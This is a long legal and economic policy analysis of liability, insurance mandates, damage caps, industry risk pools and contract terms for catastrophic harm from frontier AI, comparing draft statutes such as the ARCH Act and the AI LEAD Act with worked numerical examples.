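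A developer could comply with a badly drafted insurance mandate and still leave its victims with nothing. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Disruption of critical infrastructure is one of the ARCH Act's four kinds of catastrophe. The statute should accept a policy only if it covers every harm for which the Act makes the developer liable. An exception for harm the developer intended would be reasonable, but terrorists' misuse of a model should stay covered because it is an accident from the developer's point of view.

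Timing can also leave a claim uninsured. Many professional and cyber policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. Under the Future of Life Institute's text, victims have six years to sue from when they discovered an injury, or should have discovered it. If a developer let its policy end in the second year, no insurer would cover a claim made in the fourth. The statute should require cover for harm that happens during the policy period, whenever the victim sues. It should also specify how insurers divide the cost if deaths add up over twelve months that span two policies.

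Insurers often refuse to pay when a customer has lied to them or broken a safety condition. The threat of refusal encourages care, and Trout counts it among the insurer's tools, but a refusal can leave victims uncompensated because of the developer's misconduct. The better rule is for the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

In most states, a victim has to win a case against the policyholder before pursuing the insurer. Wisconsin lets victims sue the insurer directly, and an AI statute should do the same, because a bankruptcy court would usually freeze lawsuits against a failed developer. The statute should also specify how to divide the money when there isn't enough. With $10 billion of coverage and $100 billion of claims, the insurer could pay every victim ten cents on the dollar, or it could pay the earliest successful claims in full until the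 money ran out.

### When the cover lapses

The penalty for going uninsured has to exceed the premium. The ARCH Act limits most civil penalties to $5 million per violation. If insurance costs $100 million a year and a court counted a whole uninsured year as one violation, a developer would save $95 million by going uninsured, even after paying the penalty. A fine of twice the avoided premium would remove that incentive for a developer that can pay it.

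A fine is useless against a developer that is running out of money, so the statute needs to stop the developer from training and selling access to its model. The statute could require the insurer to give the state attorney general 60 days' notice before canceling a policy, and to remain liable until the notice expires. If the developer found no replacement in that time, it would have to pause training and withdraw the model from customers. Some hospitals or power companies may depend on the model by then, so a court should be able to allow a short, supervised wind-down, with the developer's remaining cash set aside for victims.

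Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The ARCH Act makes the model's developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, but a startup could easily go out of business by the third year. Developers of open-weight models should therefore have to buy insurance for all five years before they publish the weights.

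## Capping damages and paying in layers

Even with an insurance mandate, private policies would pay for only a small part of a $100 billion disaster. The statute must also specify who pays the rest and whether the developer's liability is capped. A cap is the most a court can make a developer pay, per incident or in total.

The state drafts don't have one. The Rhode Island bills and New York's A 8833 put no limit on damages, and the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act limits only the civil penalties a developer pays to the state. Under all of them, a developer owes the whole loss until its money runs out. A drafter who wants something else could choose:

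- A fixed cap. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and economic loss.
- A conditional cap, which a developer loses if it was grossly negligent or broke safety rules.
- Layered payment, in which different parties pay successive slices of the loss. Layers can come with a cap or without one.

### How the nuclear scheme pays

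The United States has combined layers with a cap since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power plant accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give current figures. Suppose an accident at one reactor does $30 billion of damage to the public.

1. The operator's own policy pays the first $500 million. Every large plant must carry this much private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year per site.
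2. All the operators together pay the next $15.8 billion. Each owes up to $158 million for every reactor it has in the scheme, plus a 5% surcharge if the money is running short. There are 95 reactors in the scheme, and their owners pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens.
3. Congress decides what to do about the remaining $13.7 billion. The operators don't owe it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the last layer as the government's responsibility, but the act requires less. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2210 (OpenJurist), the president must send Congress one or more compensation plans within 90 days after a court finds that the damage may exceed the cap. Congress must then take whatever action it thinks necessary. Congress could tax the nuclear industry to raise the money, but the act sets aside no funds.

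Operators pay their shared layer in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting all of it would take more than six years. The commission can ask Congress for an advance and repay it from later instalments. None of this has been tested, because no American accident has used up the first $500 million. The one with the most claims, Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

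### What a cap does to precautions

The table shows what two precautions would save a hypothetical developer each year if it had $200 billion to lose and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster.

| Precaution | Expected harm prevented | Developer saves, no cap | Developer saves, $15 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the disaster | $50 million | $50 million | $7.5 million |
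| Shrinks the disaster from $100 billion to $20 billion | $80 million | $80 million | Nothing |

Under the cap, the developer still has some reason to prevent a disaster, but it has reason to contain one only if it can bring the damage below $15 billion. For AI, containment might mean keeping the ability to shut down every copy of a model, or limiting how many power grids one model runs. A drafter should want developers to spend heavily on both.

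A developer with only $10 billion to lose has the same incentives with or without a cap above that amount, because it would go bankrupt before reaching the cap. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that because bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, a legislature loses little by setting a cap well above what developers could afford, and gains something if it also requires insurance. He would make developers strictly liable, up to the cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

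He gives no evidence for the $200 billion figure, and less development is no loss if the models that go unbuilt would have done more harm than good. The figure is also out of date. If a disaster wiped out 80% of the value Anthropic had after its first day of trading, the company would still be worth $350 billion, so a $200 billion cap could excuse it from damages it could pay. But Trout later estimated that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. A legislature can no longer set a cap that is higher than the richest developers could pay and that insurers would also cover.

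### Charging for the harm above the cap

A yearly risk fee, like the one suggested earlier for uninsurable harm, could also cover harm above the cap. In the example, a disaster with a 0.1% chance would cause $85 billion of harm above the cap, so the fee is $85 million. If the developer reduces the disaster's total harm to $20 billion, only $5 billion is above the cap and the fee falls to $5 million. The developer saves $80 million, the same as it would without a cap. If the assessor credits only half of the reduction, the developer saves $40 million.

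The nuclear scheme is a poor model here. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* sets the fee for a government indemnity at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor can produce. At the full rate, the operator of a three-million-kilowatt reactor pays $90,000 a year, no matter how carefully it runs the reactor.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticises that fee and proposes a government programme that would price the risk better. Developers would pay for each training run above a compute threshold. An agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are in a regular survey. The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own estimate and predict everyone else's. The largest rewards go to answers that turn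 out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, an expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. The agency could ignore a developer's answers when it sets that developer's own fee.

Trout prefers this to Weil's near-miss damages, which he thinks would send developers such a noisy signal that they might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety. A yearly bill is a clearer signal, but the survey rewards honesty, not accuracy, so experts who all sincerely misjudge a disaster that has never happened would still be rewarded. His sample question is also only about the likelihood of a disaster from an AI trained with a given amount of compute, so a fee based on the answers would have the same flaw he finds in the nuclear fee. The experts should instead see each model's hazard test results and estimate the risk from that model.

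### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. Such a rule gives other developers a reason to care about containment even if the one at fault doesn't. Friedman takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

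Suppose there are five developers, one causes the $100 billion disaster, and it pays $15 billion. The other four split the remaining $85 billion, or $21.25 billion each. If the developer that caused the disaster had taken a precaution that shrank it to $20 billion, the other four would owe only $1.25 billion each. With a 0.1% yearly chance of the disaster, that precaution is worth $20 million a year to each of them, or $80 million in total. They have good reason to insist on it, and even to help pay for it.

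The nuclear industry offers some evidence that companies will police each other. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and shares what it learns. Trout reports that when one utility ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the government and got the chief executive and chief operating officer fired. But money may not have been the main motive. Every operator also feared that one more accident would turn the public against all of them. American nuclear utilities also mostly served separate regions, so they risked little by letting other utilities inspect their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers and would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers inspect their work.

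Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that developers can agree on safety practices and outside audits. The exemption should cover only those agreements, or the leading companies could use safety as a pretext to keep out newcomers. The auditors should work for a separate body that can't pass on trade secrets.

Hazard tests would also be a better basis for dividing the bill than the measures he proposes. He would set each company's share by its riskiness, estimated from figures such as compute, the number of parameters in its models and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer couldn't reduce its share by being careful.

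### Whose payments to limit

A developer's rivals shouldn't have to pay $21 billion each for a disaster they didn't cause. A disaster that bad would probably cut the value of every AI company at once, and bills of that size could bankrupt several others. A pool needs to cap what each member owes, but this doesn't require capping what the responsible developer owes.

The table shows how much victims of a $100 billion disaster would collect under four rules, before any government help. Each of the five developers carries a $1 billion insurance policy, and under the rules with a pool, each owes the pool at most $3 billion.

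| Rule | Responsible developer has $2 billion | Responsible developer has $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no pool | $3 billion | $61 billion |
| $15 billion cap, no pool | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| Nuclear-style: insurance, then all five developers pay into the pool, and nobody owes more | $15 billion | $16 billion |
| Insurance, then everything the responsible developer has, then the pool | $15 billion | $73 billion |

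The pool adds $12 billion to what victims of the poorer developer receive, and the cap adds nothing. Under the nuclear-style rule, victims of the richer developer receive $57 billion less than in the last row.

In the last row, rivals pay only once the responsible company has run out of money. Friedman thinks this is probably the cleanest way to keep that company careful, but he doubts it is the best rule for AI. The rule could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough or transfer its technology to a worse owner, so he suggests that rivals might have to start paying sooner. But bankruptcy doesn't have to cause either outcome, because a court can let the company keep operating while its shareholders lose their stake to the victims, and the government can block a dangerous buyer. The statute therefore shouldn't reduce the company's liability to protect its shareholders.

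### What a cap buys

Insurers don't take on unlimited risk when damages are uncapped, because every policy has its own limit. An insurer that sells $1 billion of cover can't lose much more than that, whether its customer owes $15 billion or $100 billion. The usual argument for a cap, that insurers won't cover an unlimited risk, therefore applies only if the statute requires developers to insure their whole liability. A sensible mandate would require a fixed amount of cover instead.

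Supporters of the nuclear scheme also value certain and quick payment. At Three Mile Island, insurers had money available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to the evacuees, some of whom later returned what they hadn't spent. These payments were quick because insurance was already in place, not because liability was capped. The last of the lawsuits, however, didn't end until 2003.

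The political argument for a cap is better, because a company that would fight unlimited strict liability might accept a capped version. Nuclear operators have a liability cap, and in exchange they must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. Suppose victims of a $100 billion disaster have a 20% chance of winning a negligence case against a developer that could pay in full. They would recover $20 billion on average. Strict liability with a $30 billion cap would give them $30 billion, so they would gain from the trade, but they would lose with a $15 billion cap.

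Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability because it wanted the industry to exist, and in the 1950s companies wouldn't build reactors without protection from liability. But developers have built frontier AI without any cap, so a legislature has less reason to offer one.

### The size of the subsidy

Critics call the nuclear cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the worst accidents they might cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service puts the American liability limit for a similar accident at $47.8 billion.

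Economists disagree widely about what the cap is worth. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it saved operators about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. All three estimates depend on the chance and cost of accidents larger than any the country has had, so no one can tell from experience which is right.

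The range for AI would be even wider. A $15 billion cap on a $100 billion disaster is worth $8.5 million a year to a developer that could pay the full damages and has a 0.01% annual chance of causing the disaster. It is worth $850 million a year if that chance is 1%. Among developers rich enough to benefit from the cap, the most dangerous ones get the largest subsidy.

### A cap that careless developers lose

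A conditional cap would take this subsidy away from developers that misbehave. Suppose a developer loses the cap if it skips a set of safety tests that costs $30 million a year. With a 0.1% chance of the $100 billion disaster, skipping the tests adds $85 million a year to its expected liability, so a developer that could pay the damages will run them. The developer still has no reason to contain a disaster in ways that the rules don't mention.

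Gross negligence is a worse condition for lifting the cap than rule-breaking, because victims would again have to prove what went on inside the company. It is easier to prove that a developer skipped a listed test or hid an incident. Under either condition, the statute should require immediate payment up to the cap and leave disputes over damages above it for later.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a related bargain in which developers get immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. It also discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which pay victims without deciding who was to blame. These schemes can pay quickly, but they don't deter risky development unless riskier developers contribute more money.

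### The government's layer

After a large enough disaster, the government will probably pay something regardless of the statute. If it promises to pay in advance, it can charge for the promise and attach conditions. Trout and colleagues suggest security and transparency requirements as conditions. They add that, in return, the government could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks.

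Trout and colleagues also point to the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when deaths and property losses made up about $56 billion of an estimated $150 billion cost. Fear accounted for most of the rest, but insurers made things worse by suddenly excluding terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded planes and stopped construction. A backstop agreed in advance might prevent a similar freeze among businesses that use AI. But the federal terrorism insurance programme that followed the attacks shows why the price of a backstop matters. They call the programme simply a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

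Federal law limits what the government promises to pay when a rocket launch causes harm. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, a launch company must show that it can pay for the "maximum probable loss". The U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* allows the government to pay up to $1.5 billion beyond that amount, adjusted for inflation since 1989, but not for harm from the company's wilful misconduct. An AI statute should copy the limit but not the exception, which leaves victims worse off because the company behaved badly. The government should pay those victims and then recover the money from the developer.

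A single state can do little of this, partly because its budget is too small. Rhode Island's is about $14 billion a year. A state cap also wouldn't stop victims elsewhere from suing under their own states' laws, and some state constitutions, including Arizona's, forbid limits on damages for death or injury. The Supreme Court upheld the federal nuclear cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because Congress had promised to act if the damage exceeded the cap. So a cap or a government layer belongs in a federal statute such as the CLAIM Act, and the ARCH Act should stay uncapped.

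### Drafting the limits

Any per-incident limit, whether on the responsible developer's liability or on its rivals' payments, requires a definition of an incident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) identifies this definition as a likely source of disputes over AI insurance. A developer might call deaths in 60 hospitals 60 incidents to stay below a severity threshold, but call them one incident to benefit from a cap. The statute should therefore count harms with a common cause as one incident for both purposes. A yearly limit avoids this problem, but it leaves victims of a December disaster with only what remains after victims of a March disaster are paid.

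Inflation at 3% a year would cut the real value of a $15 billion limit to $8.3 billion in 20 years. Price-Anderson adjusts the operators' shared payments for inflation every five years, and they have risen from $95.8 million per reactor to $158 million. It does not adjust the $560 million limit for small reactors. An AI pool should probably grow with the industry's revenue as well as with inflation, because a more widely used model can do more damage.

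As with compulsory insurance, legal costs shouldn't come out of the money set aside for victims. Price-Anderson allows them to, but only if a court finds the costs reasonable and the party claiming them litigated in good faith. If legal costs took up 10% of a $16 billion fund, victims would lose $1.6 billion.

The statute also has to set the order of payment when the fund is too small to cover every claim. Suppose a $16 billion fund faces $10 billion in claims for death and injury and $30 billion for property damage. If all claimants receive the same share, each gets 40 cents on the dollar, and $12 billion goes to property owners. If death and injury claims are paid first, they are paid in full and property owners get 20 cents on the dollar. The second rule is better, since many property owners have insurance. Insurers that have already paid those owners and seek reimbursement from the fund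 should be paid last.

Paying claims in the order they arrive would be unfair to people who fall ill years later, which could easily happen after an attack with an engineered pathogen. Under Price-Anderson, once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, total payments cannot exceed 15% of the cap without the court's approval. The court then adopts a plan that sets money aside for undiscovered injuries. In the meantime, insurers and the government can make emergency payments without asking victims to give up their claims, and deduct those payments from the final award. An AI statute could copy these rules almost word for word, with the attorney general responsible for proposing the plan.

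## Dividing the cost among developers, deployers and users

A frontier model often passes through several companies before it harms anyone. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model in the cloud. If the agent harms another company, the victim might blame that business, the cloud provider, the model's original developer or the person who gave the agent its task. The statute has to specify whom the victim can sue and whether those parties can pass the cost to one another by contract.

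### Whom the victim can sue

The ARCH Act places all liability under the statute on frontier developers, an approach called channelling. It exempts deployers, resellers, cloud hosts, suppliers of data and tools, end users, and companies that build a model into their own products. The Future of Life Institute says these companies are exempt because they have little ability to test or safeguard a model someone else trained. Few of them could pay for a catastrophe either.

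Nuclear law channels liability more completely than the ARCH Act does. In many countries, victims of a reactor accident can sue only the operator. The American scheme lets them sue a supplier too, but the operators' insurance and shared fund pay on the supplier's behalf. The ARCH Act exempts deployers only from liability under the Act itself and preserves their liability under all other law. For example, if a power company carelessly gives an AI agent control of its grid, victims can still sue the company for negligence.

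That is the right choice, because deployers control some precautions that developers don't. But victims may rarely use the claim. They would have to prove that the power company was negligent, while the developer owes them the full amount regardless of fault. Most would therefore sue only the developer, and the power company would have little reason to spend $5 million on a manual override.

The developer could restore that reason by seeking contribution, which is repayment from someone else who is liable for the same harm. The ARCH Act provides for contribution only from "other responsible developers". Most states have a general contribution rule that might let the developer recover from a negligent deployer as well, but the deployer would argue that the Act's exemption protects it. Drafters could settle this by adding a sentence that allows contribution from deployers, limited to the share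 of harm their proven negligence caused. Victims would still collect their full damages from the developer first.

The exemption for hosts is also less certain when the host trains its own frontier models. Suppose a cloud company with its own frontier model offers a rival's model to customers and adds its own safety filters. Victims could argue that the company helped in "releasing" the rival's model and so belongs to the chain of development. A cloud company that did the same but had never trained a frontier model would be exempt, and the Act should treat both as hosts.

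Rhode Island's and New York's bills also make only developers strictly liable, except where a user or modifier was at fault or, in the 2025 versions, could have anticipated the conduct. Neither state's text has a rule for dividing the cost when several developers are liable. H 8052 makes that situation likely because it counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. General tort law would decide the split, and it differs between the two states. Rhode Island lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer. In New York, a defendant that was no more than half at fault often owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

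### When several developers are liable

Under the ARCH Act, all frontier developers in the chain of development are jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect their full damages from any one of them. That developer can then seek contribution from the others according to how much each one's work caused the harm.

Suppose one developer trains a base model and another frontier developer, which can pay at most $1 billion, turns it into an agent that does $10 billion of damage. The table shows who bears the loss, depending on how much of the damage the court attributes to the base model's developer.

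| Share attributed to the base model's developer | Rule | Victims collect | Base model's developer pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Joint and several | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 70% | Each pays only its own share | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| 10% | Joint and several | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 10% | Each pays only its own share | $2 billion | $1 billion |

Joint and several liability moves the risk of one developer's bankruptcy from the victims to the other developer. In the third row, this makes the base model's developer pay nine times its share. But that developer chose to license its model to a company that couldn't pay, and could have demanded proof of insurance first, while the victims chose neither company. The rule therefore seems fair for a catastrophe, at least when the developer can choose its licensees.

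The larger gap is that the chain includes only frontier developers. If a startup that has never done a large training run strips the safety training from a model, it owes nothing under the Act. The original developer pays for all the harm and, even if the startup was 90% responsible, can seek contribution from it only under general contribution law. The Act should allow contribution claims against anyone whose modification of the model helped cause the catastrophe, without making that person directly liable to the victims.

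### Making deployers pay

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* spreads liability more widely. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It is a product liability bill, so it covers ordinary harm as well as catastrophes. The victim must prove that the developer was careless, broke an express promise about its product, or sold an AI system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Only the third ground imposes strict liability.

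A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it intentionally misuses the system or makes a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that the developer had not "authorized or reasonably anticipated" and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. For example, if a firm turns an AI customer service agent into one that trades shares, and the agent then defrauds someone, the firm is liable as though it had developed the agent. This seems sensible, since only the firm could have tested the agent for its new use.

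The bill also makes deployers liable for what developers owe when the developers are insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A hospital that bought a diagnostic model from a startup could owe everything the startup would have owed. The hospital could then demand reimbursement from the startup, which helps if the startup is a foreign company with money but not if it is bankrupt. The rule gives hospitals a reason to buy from insured developers, which puts some pressure on developers to carry insurance, as a mandate would.

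Its wording creates three problems:

- The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, including for "personal" use. A student who uses a bankrupt startup's agent could therefore owe what the startup would have owed. The stand-in rule should apply only to businesses, and perhaps only to those above a certain size.
- A court can dismiss the deployer only if the developer can pay "any likely judgment". But the stand-in rule applies only if the developer "is not a party". If a developer with $2 billion is in court over $10 billion of harm, the deployer can't leave the case, yet nothing makes it liable for the missing $8 billion.
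- If both companies contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole sum, so the phrase contradicts itself. If the deployer caused 40% of a $10 million loss and has no money, the victim may collect $10 million or only $6 million.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* makes developers, distributors (including cloud hosts) and deployers jointly and severally liable if a defective frontier model causes harm and their own conduct was a proximate cause. The institute's companion bill, the ARCH Act, exempts deployers. The two choices are compatible because deployers can pay for many ordinary harms and can often prevent them, but adding a deployer such as a dental clinic to a $10 billion claim would bankrupt the clinic and barely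 help the victims.

The companion bill is stricter than the AI LEAD Act about modifications. The developer has to prove that someone altered the model in an unforeseeable way, which doesn't include routine fine-tuning, and that the alteration caused the harm.

Pearson (2026), in a comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that individual users should have a "negligence shield" because AI models are complex and unpredictable. Careful users hardly need one, since they aren't liable for negligence anyway. A shield for careless users would remove their reason to supervise an agent with access to other people's money. It would also leave victims with nobody to sue unless the developer remained liable. A legislature that wants to protect users should first make sure that a user's carelessness doesn't release the developer from liability.

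### Open-weight models

The ARCH Act has a general rule for "all catastrophic harm" and a separate clause for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of an open-weight release. It doesn't explain how the two fit together.

Victims would argue that the clause extends the general rule, because it covers derived models, including ones that might not qualify as frontier models, and doesn't contain the word "only". On this reading, the developer of the original model would remain liable under the general rule for harm in the sixth year.

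Developers would argue that the clause narrows the general rule. The chain of development already includes anyone who released the weights of a harmful model or trained a model from which it was derived. If the general rule applied in full, the five-year limit and the foreseeability test would affect almost nobody, a result courts try to avoid. Courts usually also let a specific clause override a general one, so they are more likely to adopt the developers' reading.

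Some time limit on liability is defensible. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $13,000 to match after five years. A terrorist who used the old model could by then have found or trained an equivalent, so its release would have added little to the danger. If progress slows to threefold a year, matching the model would still cost about $400,000, and its release would matter more. A foreseeability limit is harder to justify, because strict liability is meant to make developers consider risks that no court would expect them to foresee.

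The clause also produces some odd results:

- The five years apply to harm "occurring" in that period. If a model causes 60 deaths just before the deadline and 50 just after, the developer could argue that no catastrophe occurred in time.
- A thief who steals the weights hasn't made the developer "release" them, so the general rule applies with no deadline. A developer could then publish the stolen weights itself and claim the protection of the five-year limit.

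Adding the sentence "This subsection adds to subsection (b) and does not limit it" could fix most of this. If legislators want a deadline, they should state it separately, count all the harm from a catastrophe that begins before the deadline, and prevent developers whose model weights had already leaked from relying on it.

A developer's liability for modified models under the AI LEAD Act depends heavily on how courts read "authorized or reasonably anticipated". An open-weight licence can forbid customers to remove safety training, which makes the removal unauthorised, but every developer anticipates that somebody will do it. If a change must be both unauthorised and unanticipated to count as substantial, the developer stays liable. If lack of authorisation is enough, a line in the licence could end the developer's strict liability for harm that the change alone caused. The companion bill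 avoids this question because a modification doesn't count if the developer should have known that the release would enable it.

### How contracts move the cost

Once a statute makes a developer liable, the developer can use contracts to shift the cost to its customers. The terms of use that OpenAI put into force in December 2024 show the usual methods:

- An indemnity clause makes business customers pay for third parties' claims arising from their use of the service.
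- A liability limit restricts what a customer can recover from OpenAI to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater.
- An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, unless the user opts out within 30 days.
- A class action waiver makes users bring their claims one at a time.

Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama 3 models likewise required users to indemnify Meta against third parties' claims. These terms support the Future of Life Institute's complaint that developers push liability onto smaller firms. But contracts can also shift costs to developers. In late 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to cover business customers sued for copyright infringement over the models' output. Customers had worried about such claims, and the developers competed to reassure them.

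None of these clauses takes away a stranger's claim, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a small firm's agent does $50 million of damage to a hospital, the hospital can still collect all of it from a developer that is liable under the statute. The developer can then use the indemnity clause to demand that money from the small firm.

### Would prices cancel out a ban?

An economist might object that banning indemnity clauses is pointless, because a developer that can't pass its liability on to customers by contract will raise its prices instead.

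Suppose a customer's AI agent has a 0.1% yearly chance of doing $100 million of harm to strangers, an expected cost of $100,000 a year. The developer could halve that risk for $20,000 a year. If the developer bears the liability, it will take the precaution, because doing so cuts its expected liability by $50,000 a year. If an indemnity clause moves the liability to the customer, and the customer is a large bank that understands the risk, the bank will pay up to $50,000 a year more for the safer model, so the developer will still take the precaution. In this case, a ban on indemnity clauses changes only the price terms of the contract.

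This argument holds only if customers can judge the model's safety. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a model with a hidden flaw that does $10 million of harm at each. The developer owes $10 billion, but indemnity clauses let it recover the whole sum from the hospitals, because each can afford $10 million. None of the hospitals could have found the flaw, so none would have paid extra for a model without it. The developer therefore had almost no reason to look for the flaw, and the hospitals couldn't make the model safer.

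The customer's ability to pay also matters, though less for safety than one might expect. If the customer in the first example has only $1 million to lose, an indemnity clause reduces the developer's expected cost by $1,000 a year. The developer still owes strangers the other $99 million, so it takes the precaution. But an accident would bankrupt the customer over a flaw it couldn't fix, and its employees and suppliers would lose money too. A liability limit does similar damage when the customer is the victim. If an agent destroys a clinic's records, causing a $5 million loss, a refund of last year's fees won't keep the clinic open.

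So the objection holds for large, well-informed companies but not for most other customers. A general ban is simpler than one that exempts those companies. The exemption would gain little, since they can negotiate a lower price instead, and it would invite disputes about who counts as well informed.

### Wording the ban

The ARCH Act voids any contract term that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a frontier developer for liability under the Act. Liability insurers promise to do exactly that, so the clause, read literally, voids developers' insurance, along with surety bonds and guarantees from outsiders. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but an insurer facing a $1 billion claim would have a strong incentive to argue for the literal reading.

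The companion bill bans indemnities only from persons in the model's "value chain", such as distributors and deployers. An ordinary insurer isn't part of that chain. The ARCH Act should borrow this wording and state that the ban doesn't affect insurance or other proof of ability to pay.

A developer might then require its customers to buy insurance that covers the developer. The customers would pay the premiums, and their insurers would be unable to inspect the developer. Builders have used this to get around bans on indemnity clauses in construction contracts, and Texas largely banned the practice in 2012. An AI statute should ban it too.

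The ARCH Act also allows one frontier developer to indemnify another. A leading lab could license its model to a smaller frontier developer on condition that the smaller company covers all liability, which would undo the Act's division by causal share. This is less worrying than an indemnity from a hospital, because both companies understand the technology and the victims can still sue either one. The companion bill voids these indemnities too. A compromise would allow them only up to the amount of insurance or safe assets the indemnifying developer holds.

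Developers can still legally raise prices, and they should be able to, because a higher price for an agent that can control industrial equipment is a signal of its risk. But a developer could also write a contract that adds an "incident surcharge" after a disaster, equal to the customer's share of the damages. The ban should therefore cover any customer payment that depends on the developer's liability under the Act.

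Another gap is that the Act makes indemnity clauses unenforceable only "in any court of this State". A developer whose contract chooses another state's law and courts could try to enforce the indemnity there. The Act overrides such choices only for claims under the Act, and a claim for indemnity is an ordinary contract claim. The other state's court might still refuse to enforce the indemnity out of respect for the ban, but only a federal statute could guarantee that result.

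Title II of the AI LEAD Act would forbid, nationwide, contract terms that waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summary explains that this covers contracts with consumers as well as with deployers. The bill does not mention indemnity clauses. A deployer could argue that an indemnity limits the developer's liability in practice, but the developer would answer that it still owes the victim the full damages. Adding "or requires a deployer to indemnify a developer" to the list of forbidden terms would ban these clauses explicitly.

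One advantage of Title II over the ARCH Act is that the US attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that includes a forbidden term. The ARCH Act only makes the term ineffective, so a developer loses little by leaving it in. Some customers would read it and assume they had to pay.

The table compares the drafts. Where a draft does not address the issue, a court could still refuse to enforce a particular contract term as unfair or against public policy.

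| Contract term | Rhode Island and New York bills | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer indemnifies developer | Silent | Void | Unclear | Void |
| One frontier developer indemnifies another | Silent | Allowed | Unclear | Void |
| Insurer covers developer | Silent | Void if read literally | Allowed | Allowed |
| Liability limit | Silent | No effect on claims under the Act | Banned if unreasonable | Void |
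| Forced arbitration | Silent | No effect on claims under the Act, but federal law probably prevails | Probably banned | Void, but federal law probably prevails |

### The federal limit on banning arbitration

A state can void an indemnity clause or a liability limit, but it has much less power over arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that apply to any contract, such as fraud. In nursing home injury and death cases, West Virginia's highest court refused to enforce arbitration agreements signed before the dispute. The US Supreme Court held in *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012) that federal law doesn't allow a state to exempt a whole category of claims in this way. The ARCH Act makes the same kind of exemption for catastrophic AI harm, so that provision would probably fail, but the act's severability clause should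 save the rest.

Congress can make exceptions to the Federal Arbitration Act, as it did in 2022 for sexual assault and harassment claims, but it should name arbitration explicitly when it does. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the federal statute in question barred consumers from waiving their rights and referred to a right to sue. The AI LEAD Act's ban on ruling out "any forum" is stronger than that statute's wording, but adding the word "arbitration" would remove doubt about whether the ban covers it. Trahan could put the same sentence in the CLAIM Act.

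Arbitration clauses don't matter for most victims. A hospital hacked by a stranger's agent usually hasn't agreed to one, so it can go to court. The 2025 Rhode Island and New York bills cover only non-users, few of whom will have accepted the developer's terms. Arbitration clauses matter much more under Rhode Island's 2026 bill, H 8052, which lets users sue. If an agent ruins thousands of users' laptops, a clause that forbids class actions could leave each user with an $800 claim that isn't worth bringing. If a user dies, state law differs on whether the clause binds the family.

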